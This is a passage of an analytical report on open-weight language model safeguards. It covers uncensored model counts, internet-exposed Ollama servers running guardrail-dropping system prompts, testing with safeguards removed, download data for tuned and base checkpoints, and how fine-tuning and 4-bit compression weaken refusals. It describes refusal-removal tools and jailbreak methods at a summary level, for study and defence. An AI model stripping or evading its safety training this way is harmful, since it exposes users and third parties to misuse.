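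Other researchers have counted different numbers of uncensored models. In 2025 Bahrad Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 from Hugging Face, and another study from that year, which 10a Labs also cites, identified about 11,000. The totals depend on how each study searched and what it counted as a separate model, so none is a reliable census. According to the 10a Labs summary, Sokhansanj found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. They still refused about a quarter, though rewording the requests probably gets past many of those refusals.

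Both studies found that a small group of producers made a large share of the models. Sokhansanj attributed 60% of the models to the top 5% of producers. In the 10a Labs data, 61% of producers had released just one uncensored model, while 22 accounts had made 31% of the originals. Copying was even more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies.

Most of the people who make the copies are not the people who remove the refusals, and some may not care about refusals at all. Uncensored models make up 80% of what the busiest copying account publishes and 74% of what the second publishes. The second account selects models whose descriptions contain words associated with uncensoring. The share is only 6% for the third account, whose owner converts models in bulk, including uncensored ones. That person would probably have compressed a version with its refusals intact just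 as readily, so by the test they are careless, even though deliberate misusers benefit from the copies.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

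These figures count projects and are weak evidence of how much those projects are used. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each, so many may have hardly any users. But serious criminal groups have good reason to keep their code off public sites, so the most harmful applications may be missing.

The test is not enough on its own for the ambiguous applications. General chatbots make up 37% of the whole collection, and applications that process documents make up 16%. Someone who picks an uncensored model to summarise court records may simply be tired of false refusals, and might go back to a safeguarded model if the safeguard were more accurate. Someone who writes explicit fiction for adults wants the safeguard gone because it blocks what they are writing, but they may harm nobody. So when the answer to the test is no, it also matters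 what the person wanted that the safeguard would have blocked. Only people who wanted something harmful are deliberate misusers. Counting everyone who downloads an uncensored model as a misuser would overstate the number of misusers and understate how much harm each one causes.

The deployers of these applications picked a model without refusals, and end users may not realise that there was a choice. Of the projects, 110 mention Telegram, a messaging service on which a chatbot can reach people with no technical skill.

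Some uses are clearly deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The people who make this material would not keep a safeguard even if it cost less or the defaults changed. This harm is already happening, which matters for any estimate of *H*.

### Machines left open to strangers

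Careless deployment and deliberate misuse can also occur on the same computer. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. By default it accepts requests only from that machine, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a scan over 293 days found 175,108 machines opened in this way, across 130 countries. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked on the scan with Censys, a firm that maps the internet.

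Many of the machines were online only briefly, and 36% appeared in the scan exactly once. A persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. About 48% of all the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. Tool calling makes an open machine more dangerous to its owner as well as to others, because a stranger may be able to get private files by asking the model for them.

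Changing a default is not enough to show intent to misuse a model. The owners appear to fail the test because they switched off Ollama's restriction to the local machine, a safeguard that was free and on by default. But most of them probably wanted to reach their own model from a phone or another computer, not share it with the world, and the restriction prevented this legitimate use. If Ollama had offered remote access with a password already set up, they would have had no reason to remove the password.

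At least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard system prompts that instructed the model to drop its guardrails. The true number may be higher, because the scan could read only prompts visible to outsiders. The count also excludes uncensored models, which don't need such a prompt. The people who installed these prompts didn't want the model's refusals, but they may still have been careless about access, since someone who wants an unrestricted model for private use has no obvious reason to share it with strangers. The same person can deliberately remove one safeguard and neglect another, so the test has to be applied to each safeguard separately.

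According to SentinelLABS, deliberate misusers could use these machines to generate spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity and no AI company monitors them. They could also send harmful traffic through the machines, many of which are on home internet connections, so the traffic can look as if it comes from an ordinary household.

If a fraudster uses a careless owner's machine, the fraudster does the harm, but the owner decides which safeguards are on. A password or a filter on that machine would restrain the fraudster, just as the bank's filter restrains a customer who asks for a phishing message. This harm therefore belongs in the careless group's *H* in the formula. Leaving it out would undervalue any safeguard that careless owners are likely to keep.

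How much to add is uncertain. SentinelLABS counted the open machines but gives no figure for how often strangers use them to do harm. A fraudster who finds one closed can run a model at home or look for another open machine, so closing a machine would prevent only part of the harm done through it. Closing machines would help most against misusers who have no suitable hardware or who depend on someone else's IP address to hide their own.

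### Testing a model without its safeguards

A safeguard that can be removed won't stop someone intent on misuse for long, so developers who want to know whether an open-weight model could contribute to a catastrophe test it with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Removable safeguards offer even less reassurance when the potential harm is catastrophic, because a single successful group could be enough to cause it. If 99% of users keep the refusals but the other 1% includes that group, the high overall rate doesn't help much.

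Testing only the released version can be badly misleading. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families before and after removing their safeguards. They gave each version a score:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

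In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so the original models already had this knowledge even when they refused to share it. Compliance rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% once the safeguards were removed.

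For example, if the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of dangerous requests, they score about 0.03 and 0.04. If both comply with 95%, they score about 0.52 and 0.81. A developer who tested only the released versions, with their safeguards in place, would see almost no increase in danger as the models grew. The real results were similar, except that one 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied unusually often even with its safeguards.

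A developer can't count on a model getting worse when someone removes its safeguards. One general approach to removing them lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another had almost no effect on quality.

The score is only a rough guide to real danger, because answering multiple-choice questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that they may have overestimated the risk if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Both model families are old, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering. These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but they do little to justify testing only the released version, which Dombrowski and colleagues believed was usual among the leading open-weight developers at the time.

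However, a test without safeguards is misleading about careless deployers, because most of them never remove the refusals on purpose, though some damage them by accident when they fine-tune a model. Kumma's problem arose with GPT-4o's safety training still in place, and testing GPT-4o without its safeguards would not have shown how the bear behaved after 40 minutes. To learn about careless deployment, a developer has to test the released version in the kind of product people build with it. A good result on either test doesn't make up for a bad result on the other.

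### Whether small obstacles deter anyone

Many deliberate misusers are probably lazier than the ones described so far, who will do whatever it takes. Someone who wants to harass a former colleague might ask a model for help, get a refusal and give up. He would rather the safeguard weren't there, but he won't spend an evening removing it. If most misusers are like him, even a safeguard that is easy to remove could prevent a lot of harm.

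The 10a Labs data offer some support. Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of how models operate internally, and producers released about 89 uncensored originals a month. Then someone published a tool that automated the process. Over the next four and a half months, producers released an average of about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Evidently many people had been willing to make uncensored models but had found it too much trouble.

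The tool can't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. That leaves roughly 155 a month, still well above 89, that came from other methods or that 10a Labs couldn't trace to the tool. Some of these may have been made with the tool but not labelled, but there were probably also more open-weight models worth altering and more people interested in them.

More importantly, difficulty at this stage deters only the people who make uncensored models. Everyone else can download an existing one, and 89 new ones a month gave them plenty to choose from. The main obstacle for the man with the grudge is finding an uncensored model and getting it to run.

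That effort seems to matter a great deal. New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, as Ollama's library of ready-to-run models was maturing and months before the automated tool appeared. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is in Ollama's library and installs with one command.

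So the number of applications followed ease of installation more closely than the supply of models. This is only a coincidence in timing, and 10a Labs doesn't compare these applications with ordinary AI applications, which were probably multiplying too. Programmers who publish their projects may also respond to convenience differently from people who want to do harm. But it would be surprising if convenience mattered to programmers and not at all to casual misusers, who generally have less skill.

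Small obstacles may achieve much less when substitutes are easy to find. In the study of adult websites described earlier, some sites began restricting access, and only about a fifth of the time people had spent on them disappeared.

How much harm an obstacle prevents depends on which misusers give up. In the invented example, 10 misusers cause 300 units of harm. Suppose six of them are casual, and an obstacle makes three of those give up. If all 10 cause equal harm, the obstacle prevents 90 units. But persistence and harm probably go together, since a fraud operation tries harder and does more damage than a man with a grudge. If the casual misusers cause 5 units each and the other four cause 67.5 each, the obstacle prevents only 15 units, or 5% of the misusers' harm.

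Those 15 units are still more than the 10.8 the developer would gain by improving the filter's effect from 80% to 95%. The friction argument is therefore somewhat persuasive for common harms such as harassment and amateur fraud, where many culprits each do limited damage. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons or large cyberattacks, because the few people capable of those are the least likely to give up after a refusal.

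## Measuring which checkpoints developers choose

A refusal can deter a casual misuser only if his model has had safety training, and careless deployers depend on that training too. The invented example assumed that refusals were working for 95% of careful deployers and 85% of careless ones. Public records show how often people download and build on tuned and base checkpoints, but they can't confirm figures like these.

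### Downloads of tuned and base checkpoints

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. They sort the models into seven size classes and list the ten most downloaded checkpoints in each, as of 23 May 2026. Sometimes a tuned checkpoint and its base both appear, but when only one does, the other can have no more downloads than the tenth model on the list. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 152.4 million downloads and the tenth model in its class had 30.2 million. Its base is not on the list, so it has at most about 17% of the pair's downloads.

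| Model | Tuned (millions) | Base (millions) | Base share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.9 | 20.6 | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | under 30.2 | 31.2 | over 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 50% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 6.1 | 4.8 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.6 | 52.4 | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.9 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8 | under 30.2 | under 19% |
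| Llama-3.1-8B | 152.4 | under 30.2 | under 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.6 | under 3.4 | under 14% |

The pairs with two exact figures make base checkpoints look more popular than they usually are, because a pair has two exact figures only if its base reaches the top ten. The last three rows are probably more typical of models that companies put into products.

The limits in those rows assume that Lambert and Brand left out no qualifying model when they reviewed their candidates. A rough check for Llama-3.1-8B uses Meta's page for the base model, which showed about 1.57 million downloads in one month in mid-2026. At that rate, the model would have had about 34 million downloads in the 22 months between its release and the snapshot. The base model is therefore probably not far below the limit, and its true share is probably nearer to 17% than to 5%.

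The top row is hard to believe as a record of what people do. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so 20.6 million full copies would come to nearly 17 billion gigabytes. Very few organisations have the hardware to run it. Lambert and Brand count every request to the server that holds a model's files, so a single program that repeatedly requests the same file can add thousands of downloads.

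Among Meta's 8-billion-parameter models, the base version has half of the downloads for Llama 3, released in April 2024, but less than 17% for Llama 3.1, released that July. Developers' preferences can't have changed that much in three months. A popular tutorial or an automated test that still loads the older base model could produce the difference, so a single pair isn't a reliable guide to what developers want.

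### What a plain name means

Anyone who sorts checkpoints by name needs to know each developer's naming convention. Meta gives the plain name to the base model, so Llama-3.1-8B has had no safety training and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, did the same with Qwen2.5 but reversed the rule for Qwen3, so Qwen3-1.7B is the tuned checkpoint and Qwen3-1.7B-Base is its base. Han and Takahashi (2026) test models from both families in *Safety Direction Adapter* and label the plain Qwen3 name as the official tuned release and the plain Llama name as the version before instruction training. Google adds a suffix to both versions of Gemma 3: "it" for the tuned one and "pt" for the base.

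The download lists are therefore easy to misread. Qwen3-4B, with 46.3 million downloads, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with 44.5 million, are both tuned models, and the second is a later update. Mistaking the first for the base model would credit the base with 51% of the pair's downloads.

People who download by name can make the same mistake. Suppose the hobbyist builds his companion app on Qwen3-8B and then wants to try a Llama model of the same size. He follows the same naming pattern, downloads Llama-3.1-8B, and gets a model that was not trained to refuse requests. He still counts as a careless deployer by the test in the previous section.

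The hobbyist may notice that the replies are odd, but Meta's page for the base model doesn't make the mistake obvious. The sample code there has a note about running "conversational inference", and its prompt is "Hey how are you doing today?" He might fix the replies by fine-tuning the model on example chats, which would give him a fluent companion that still had no safety training.

The opposite mistake does less damage. A researcher who wants a base model and downloads Qwen3-8B gets a tuned one instead. This may spoil her experiment, but it doesn't remove a safeguard.

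Some evidence suggests that a checkpoint's name affects how many people download it. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B pair, the plain name refers to the base checkpoint, which has 33% of downloads. In the closest Qwen3 pair, Qwen3-0.6B, the plain name refers to the tuned checkpoint, which has 108 million downloads. The base has fewer than 11.8 million, at most 10% of the pair's total. Some people who downloaded the Qwen2.5 base may have chosen it because it had the plain name. But this compares only two pairs, and Qwen3-0.6B is the most downloaded model in its size class, possibly because automated tests use it.

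Developers also use the names loosely when they describe their own work. The model card *Finetuned Llama-3.2-1B Model*, by the user harpreetsahota, describes a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, but Hugging Face lists the parent as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The paper *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) reports selecting instruct models, but names one of the candidates as "Llama3-8B". A reader who typed that name into Hugging Face could easily end up with the base model.

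### Running a model and building on it

Download counts include both people who run a checkpoint as it is and people who build something from it. But Hugging Face also keeps a "model tree" for each checkpoint, which links it to its published derivatives.

Han and Takahashi used these trees for a census on 7 January 2026. They ranked text-generation models with one to two billion parameters, released since September 2024, by number of fine-tunes. The Llama-3.2-1B base came first with 845. It also had 617 adapters, 25 merges and 230 compressed copies.

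The census doesn't give a separate figure for the tuned checkpoint, but the page of any derivative shows how many fine-tunes its parent has. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had 1,233 fine-tunes in March 2026, according to harpreetsahota's page, and 1,799 in August, according to andreolf's page, *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct*. The Llama 3.1 base had 1,746 in April, according to bhujith10's *Uploaded model*, and the tuned checkpoint had 2,831 in July, according to basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*.

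| Model | Fine-tunes of the base | Fine-tunes of the tuned checkpoint | Base share of fine-tunes | Base share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 845 (January) | 1,233 (March) | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,746 (April) | 2,831 (July) | 38% | under 17% |

The counts for the tuned checkpoints are two or three months newer than the count for the base, so the table understates the base's share. If the number of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fine-tunes grew as fast before March as it did afterwards, there were roughly 1,000 in January, and the base's share was then about 46%.

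People who build on the 8B model seem to choose the base version far more often than people who download it. That makes sense if most downloads of an 8B model come from people who want to chat with it or put it straight into a product. A 1B model is less useful as it stands, so its downloads may come mostly from people experimenting.

Several things distort the fine-tune counts. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million Hugging Face models, using tags in each model's metadata to link derivatives to their parents. A missing or wrong tag produces a missing or wrong link. Private derivatives don't appear in the data.

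Plain copies can also appear as fine-tunes. Andreolf offers a compressed copy of Meta's tuned checkpoint, and Hugging Face lists it as a fine-tune even though its page states that the weights were not changed in any other way. The same is true of basecompute's copy for Apple computers. Meta's own tuned checkpoint can also count as a fine-tune of its base. A Hugging Face employee proposed that label for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Add `base_model` metadata*. That adds only one to the base's total. Repackagers probably add many more to the tuned checkpoint's total, since most people who want a compressed copy want a model to chat with. The base's share of genuine fine-tuning is therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

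A count of direct fine-tunes also misses later generations. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM model with 146 derivatives, of which only 18 came directly from the original. Five of those were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed copies.

The totals are approximate. Han and Takahashi did their own search and found 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters for Llama-3.2-1B, including those made from the tuned checkpoint. Hugging Face counted 1,462 for the base checkpoint alone. Han and Takahashi searched only text-generation models, which may explain part of the gap.

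Download counts are a poor measure of how much developers build on a model. In the census, the Llama-3.2-1B base has about 1.68 million downloads and the Gemma 3 1B base has about 41,000. That is 41 times as many downloads for the Llama base, but it has only 2.3 times as many fine-tunes. Downloads by automated tests may explain much of this mismatch. Names may also matter, because typing the plain model name doesn't retrieve Google's base.

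Adapters make download counts even harder to interpret, because anyone who uses one also has to load the original checkpoint. Some downloads of a base model therefore come from people running a derivative of it, which may have had its own safety training.

### How people make derivatives

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 851,000 Hugging Face models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They paid trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which had about half of all downloads, and record details such as each model's parent and how its makers had altered it.

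The most common alteration was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the output its maker wants and accounted for 21% of downloads. Continued pretraining, which trains the model on more raw text, accounted for 16%, and quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, for 4%. About 7% of downloads were of models altered two or more times. These figures include image, speech and classification models, so they may not hold for chat models alone.

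Quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

Downloads from a repackager don't count towards the original developer's total, which skews the comparison between tuned and base checkpoints. Two of the ten most downloaded models created that year were compressed copies of small, tuned chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. If other repackagers also favor tuned models, the official counts leave out many people who run them, and base checkpoints make up a smaller share of actual use than of official downloads.

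### What developers look for

Meta's Llama 3.1 model card has one sentence of advice on which version to choose. Meta intends the tuned models for "assistant-like chat" and says developers can adapt the base models for a variety of language tasks. A company that wants to train a customer assistant on its old support tickets fits both descriptions. The sentence doesn't mention safety. Much further down the card, Meta explains that it gave the tuned models safety training partly to save developers work, but someone who has already picked a version may never read that far.

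People who use fine-tuning tools seem to favour the tuned version, at least for small models. Unsloth, which makes a popular fine-tuning tool, publishes copies of both Llama-3.2-1B checkpoints. The tuned copy, *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct*, had 390,823 monthly downloads in August 2026, and the base, *llama 3.2 1b*, had 120,955 in September. The base's share was about 24%, compared with 43% for Meta's own copies. Some people who download the tuned copy probably run it without training it.

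Research papers often explain how their teams chose a model. In the study of open-source software mentioned above, the team listed privacy, the type of model, its fit with the available hardware, and how much text it could process at once, but not safety. The team preferred instruct models because they follow detailed prompts well, so it got the trained refusals without looking for them. *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (2026) describes a search for openly available models with fewer than 8 billion parameters that could run on a laptop. Of the 64 models on a coding test's leaderboard, 10 met the size and openness requirements, and the team chose among them by their scores on the test.

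Neither team had much reason to worry about harmful requests, since both used the models to analyse papers and code. A toymaker should weigh safety more heavily, but these papers can't show whether toymakers do.

Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads in the wider market, and they call size one of the most important factors in choosing a model. They also think that people who use open models choose the best performer by default.

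Developers' model cards give another hint. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. A language model judged that 82% of these cards described the task and 28% named the training data, but only 11% documented anything about safety. The 11% may be too high, because in their notes on selected models, Han and Takahashi count a statement that someone has removed the refusals as safety documentation. However, a developer can care about safety without writing about it.

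Older evidence suggests that many developers struggle to get a model working at all. *Challenges of Using Pre-trained Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,896 questions about pretrained models posted on the programming help site Stack Overflow between 2018 and mid-2023. About 74% had no accepted answer, compared with 58% of other questions. Accepted answers took a median of 851 minutes to arrive, compared with 55 minutes for other topics. The main problems included fine-tuning, understanding outputs and managing memory. A developer who has waited 14 hours for help will probably keep whatever works, including the checkpoint in the sample code.

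François and colleagues strongly recommend that developers consult safety benchmarks when they choose a model, and they list some to use. They add that there are too few for models that handle images or sound as well as text. None of these studies asked developers to rank safety against size, price or quality, but they do show that developers can have good reasons unrelated to safety for picking a tuned checkpoint. Those developers get the refusals with a product they wanted anyway. When the base model suits the job better, as it can for a developer with plenty of training data, nothing in these criteria would lead the developer to add the refusals it lacks.

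### What the counts can support

Automated downloads are the most obvious problem. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a common program for running models, whose software tests automatically download an old Meta model called OPT-125M. Hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To limit the effect, they count only one download per user per day and, for some analyses, ignore downloads more than a year after a model's creation. Lambert and Brand screened their older data for unusual spikes but didn't screen downloads from August 2025 onwards. Longpre and colleagues have published their weekly download data, so someone could recalculate the shares of tuned and base checkpoints with the stricter rules.

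Download counts barely reflect some heavy uses of a model. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it on its own machines for a million customers adds one download, while a student who reinstalls the same model every day for a month adds about 30. Cloud companies may also serve all their customers from their own copies.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by many companies, show how far use and downloads can differ. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the text processed by the service's leading open models in January 2025, but that none was in the monthly top ten by August. Llama remained the most downloaded family until September. Lambert and Brand argue that the different measures of usage generally agree with downloads. That may be true of broad trends between countries, but it doesn't validate using downloads to compare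 two versions of the same model.

Even an accurate count of base downloads wouldn't show how many people lack safeguards. A researcher may want the base to study how training changes a model. A company may add its own safety training. Han and Takahashi, for example, tested a Llama model that someone had trained on Nvidia's content-safety data. Other people use a base for tasks like sorting invoices, where refusals hardly matter. A base download isn't a sign of bad intent either, since someone who wants to misuse a model can get an uncensored one that already follows instructions.

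So the 43% for Llama-3.2-1B does not measure the share of users without refusals, and subtracting it from 100% does not give an inheritance rate. It is much safer to conclude that most people who run popular mid-sized models use tuned checkpoints. For the Llama-3.1-8B base to have even half of the pair's real downloads, about 80% of the tuned checkpoint's downloads would have to be spurious and all of the base's would have to be real. The repackagers' choice of tuned models also supports this conclusion.

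The finding that builders choose the base more often than other users do also holds up fairly well, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. Its base has 38% of the fine-tunes and at most 17% of the downloads. Spurious downloads could explain that gap only if they were about two-thirds of the tuned checkpoint's total and none of the base's. The known errors in the fine-tune counts mostly understate the base's share, because the tuned checkpoint's figure is newer and probably includes more plain copies.

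This limits how much a developer can achieve by making a tuned checkpoint's refusals harder to damage. If roughly two in five published fine-tunes start from the base, the improvement can't affect them, because the base has no refusals to protect. Their makers would have to add safety training themselves, start from the tuned checkpoint, or put a filter around the finished model.

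## Testing whether safety tuning survives what developers do to a model

A company building a customer assistant may take a model tuned to refuse harmful requests and train it further on old support tickets. Afterward, the model may refuse far fewer of these requests, even if the tickets contain nothing harmful. The company probably won't notice, because its customers rarely make harmful requests.

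### Ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training on a few deliberately harmful examples largely removed both models' refusals. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, also weakened the refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues worried that the developer of a chatbot for high school students, for example, might trust the original model's safety training and never check how much of it remained after fine-tuning.

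Newer models have the same problem. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. They then tested each version on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

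How much the models' refusals weakened depended heavily on the type of training data. For seven of the models, Cao and colleagues trained a small adapter three times on each dataset, which gave 21 versions per dataset. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals by at least 10 points in all 21 versions, training on Dolly did so in 18, and training on a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Training on school maths problems did so in three, all versions of the same model, and training on medical exam questions in none. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on any of the three instruction datasets it complied with between 34% and 59%, but after maths or medical training it never exceeded 1.4%. Support tickets probably resemble the instruction datasets more closely, since each one pairs a request with a helpful answer.

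A developer can't rely on someone else's safety test, even if it used the same model and training data. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, the rate of harmful compliance typically differed by about 5 points, and once by 26. Keeping the training short doesn't necessarily protect refusals either. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 1,600 examples, and 9 of those points came in the first 200.

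Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might weaken a model's safety because the model forgets its safety training, or because training it to be more helpful works against its refusals. To test for forgetting, Cao and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. When it read activations at the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

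The change appeared later, just before the reply begins. In the versions with weakened refusals, harmful and harmless requests were typically 38% as far apart there as in the original model, compared with 87% in the other versions. So the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but this has less influence on what they do. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals on the output side. The probe results show a strong association but don't establish a cause, and the probes were less accurate on requests from other collections. Still, the results suggest that a repair might not need to reteach the model what is harmful.

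### An audit of published derivatives

Cao and colleagues made their own fine-tuned models, so their results don't show what has happened to the models people publish. Han and Takahashi tested 14 small checkpoints from Hugging Face, nine in the Llama-3.2-1B family and five in the Qwen3-1.7B family. They used 15 benchmarks to give each checkpoint four scores out of 100, where higher is always better: safety (refusing harmful requests), cyber misuse (refusing to help with attacks on computers), excessive refusal (answering harmless requests) and general ability.

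The reference for the Llama family was Meta's tuned checkpoint, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 55.8 for safety and 61.0 for cyber misuse. The table shows how much the other eight models' scores differ from these, with negative numbers meaning worse scores.

| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, the base checkpoint | −17.5 | −34.5 | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | Base |
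| Instruct-v2-FC, for operating other software | −5.7 | +4.3 | Probably Instruct |
| code-instruct, for programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | Base |
| CyberXP_Agent, for assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | Probably Instruct |
| Abliterated, with refusals removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | Probably Instruct |
| APIGen-FC, for operating other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | Probably Instruct |
| Vikhr-Instruct, for following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | Probably Instruct |
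| Mean | −4.9 | −4.8 | |

The model card, *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, lists the base checkpoint as the starting point, so the model in the second row had no trained refusals to lose. The row therefore doesn't show that training on safety data made the model much less safe, although it seems to. Compared with that base, the model scored 3.3 points better for safety and 4.6 better for cyber misuse. The gain may have been so small because its maker used only 500 training examples. The card describes the model's safety awareness as "Enhanced" but gives no measurements.

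The programming model was also built from the base model, according to its page, *llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct* (2025). It scored 14.4 points better than the base model for safety and 32.4 points better for cyber misuse, although its training data was about code. It may have learned to follow instructions in general, including Han and Takahashi's instruction to every model to refuse unsafe requests.

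The weights support this account of the models' origins. Han and Takahashi measured how much one set of weights in each model differed from the Instruct version. The difference was 18.3% for the base and both models that started from it, but 0.9% to 3.8% for the other five, which suggests that those five started from Instruct.

The mean losses of 4.9 points for safety and 4.8 for cyber misuse include the base model, which isn't a derivative. Without it, they fall to 3.1 and 0.6. The five models that probably started from Instruct averaged 0.9 points worse than Instruct on safety and 5.6 points better on cyber misuse. The audit is therefore good evidence that starting from the base checkpoint matters, but weak evidence that fine-tuning a tuned checkpoint usually damages its refusals. Han and Takahashi also picked the models by hand for variety, so their averages can't show how common the damage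 is on Hugging Face.

Another odd result is that the model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points for safety. The shared system prompt may explain this. It told every model to refuse unsafe or illegal requests, and a model can follow that instruction even after losing some of its trained refusals. Or the removal may have barely worked, since Han and Takahashi found that the internal pattern associated with refusal was almost identical to the one in Instruct. The result is not a reason to think that uncensored models are nearly as safe as the originals, because Sokhansanj found that they often complied with unsafe requests.

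The system prompt also limits what we can learn from the audit about careless deployers. A hobbyist who writes a prompt about being a fun companion doesn't tell the model to refuse anything, so his model could do worse than it did in the audit.

A difference of two or three points between scores means little, because the scoring was unreliable. Three AI models each chose one of two labels for every answer, and the majority decided. On about 276,000 answers from the later tests of the repair patch, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected if each had picked a label by coin toss. Differences as large as the base checkpoint's are easier to believe.

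Fine-tuning can also make a model less helpful without making it less safe. On average, the four Qwen derivatives were 0.7 points better than their tuned parent on safety but 20.1 points worse at answering harmless requests. A deployer who tested only harmful requests would have missed this decline.

### Compressed copies

Most people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone use a 4-bit copy, which rounds each parameter to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals and found that the effect on refusals depended on the model.

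The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past refusals), and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied a compliant opening for the reply, and the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Those two figures come from an AI judge. Kaya's own reading of a sample suggested a larger rise of about 19 points, plus or minus roughly 14. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

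To find out why, Kaya added random errors to the first two models, as large as those from the rounding. On average, these hardly changed the models' behaviour, so the effect seems to depend on exactly how the rounding changes each parameter, and therefore on the program that makes the copy. Copies that Kaya made with the program llama.cpp, in a common format called Q4_K_M, showed no significant shift for either model. Kaya also cites an audit by Sahil Kadadekar from earlier in 2026, in which no Q4_K_M copy changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, while some other forms of compression changed it by up to 57.

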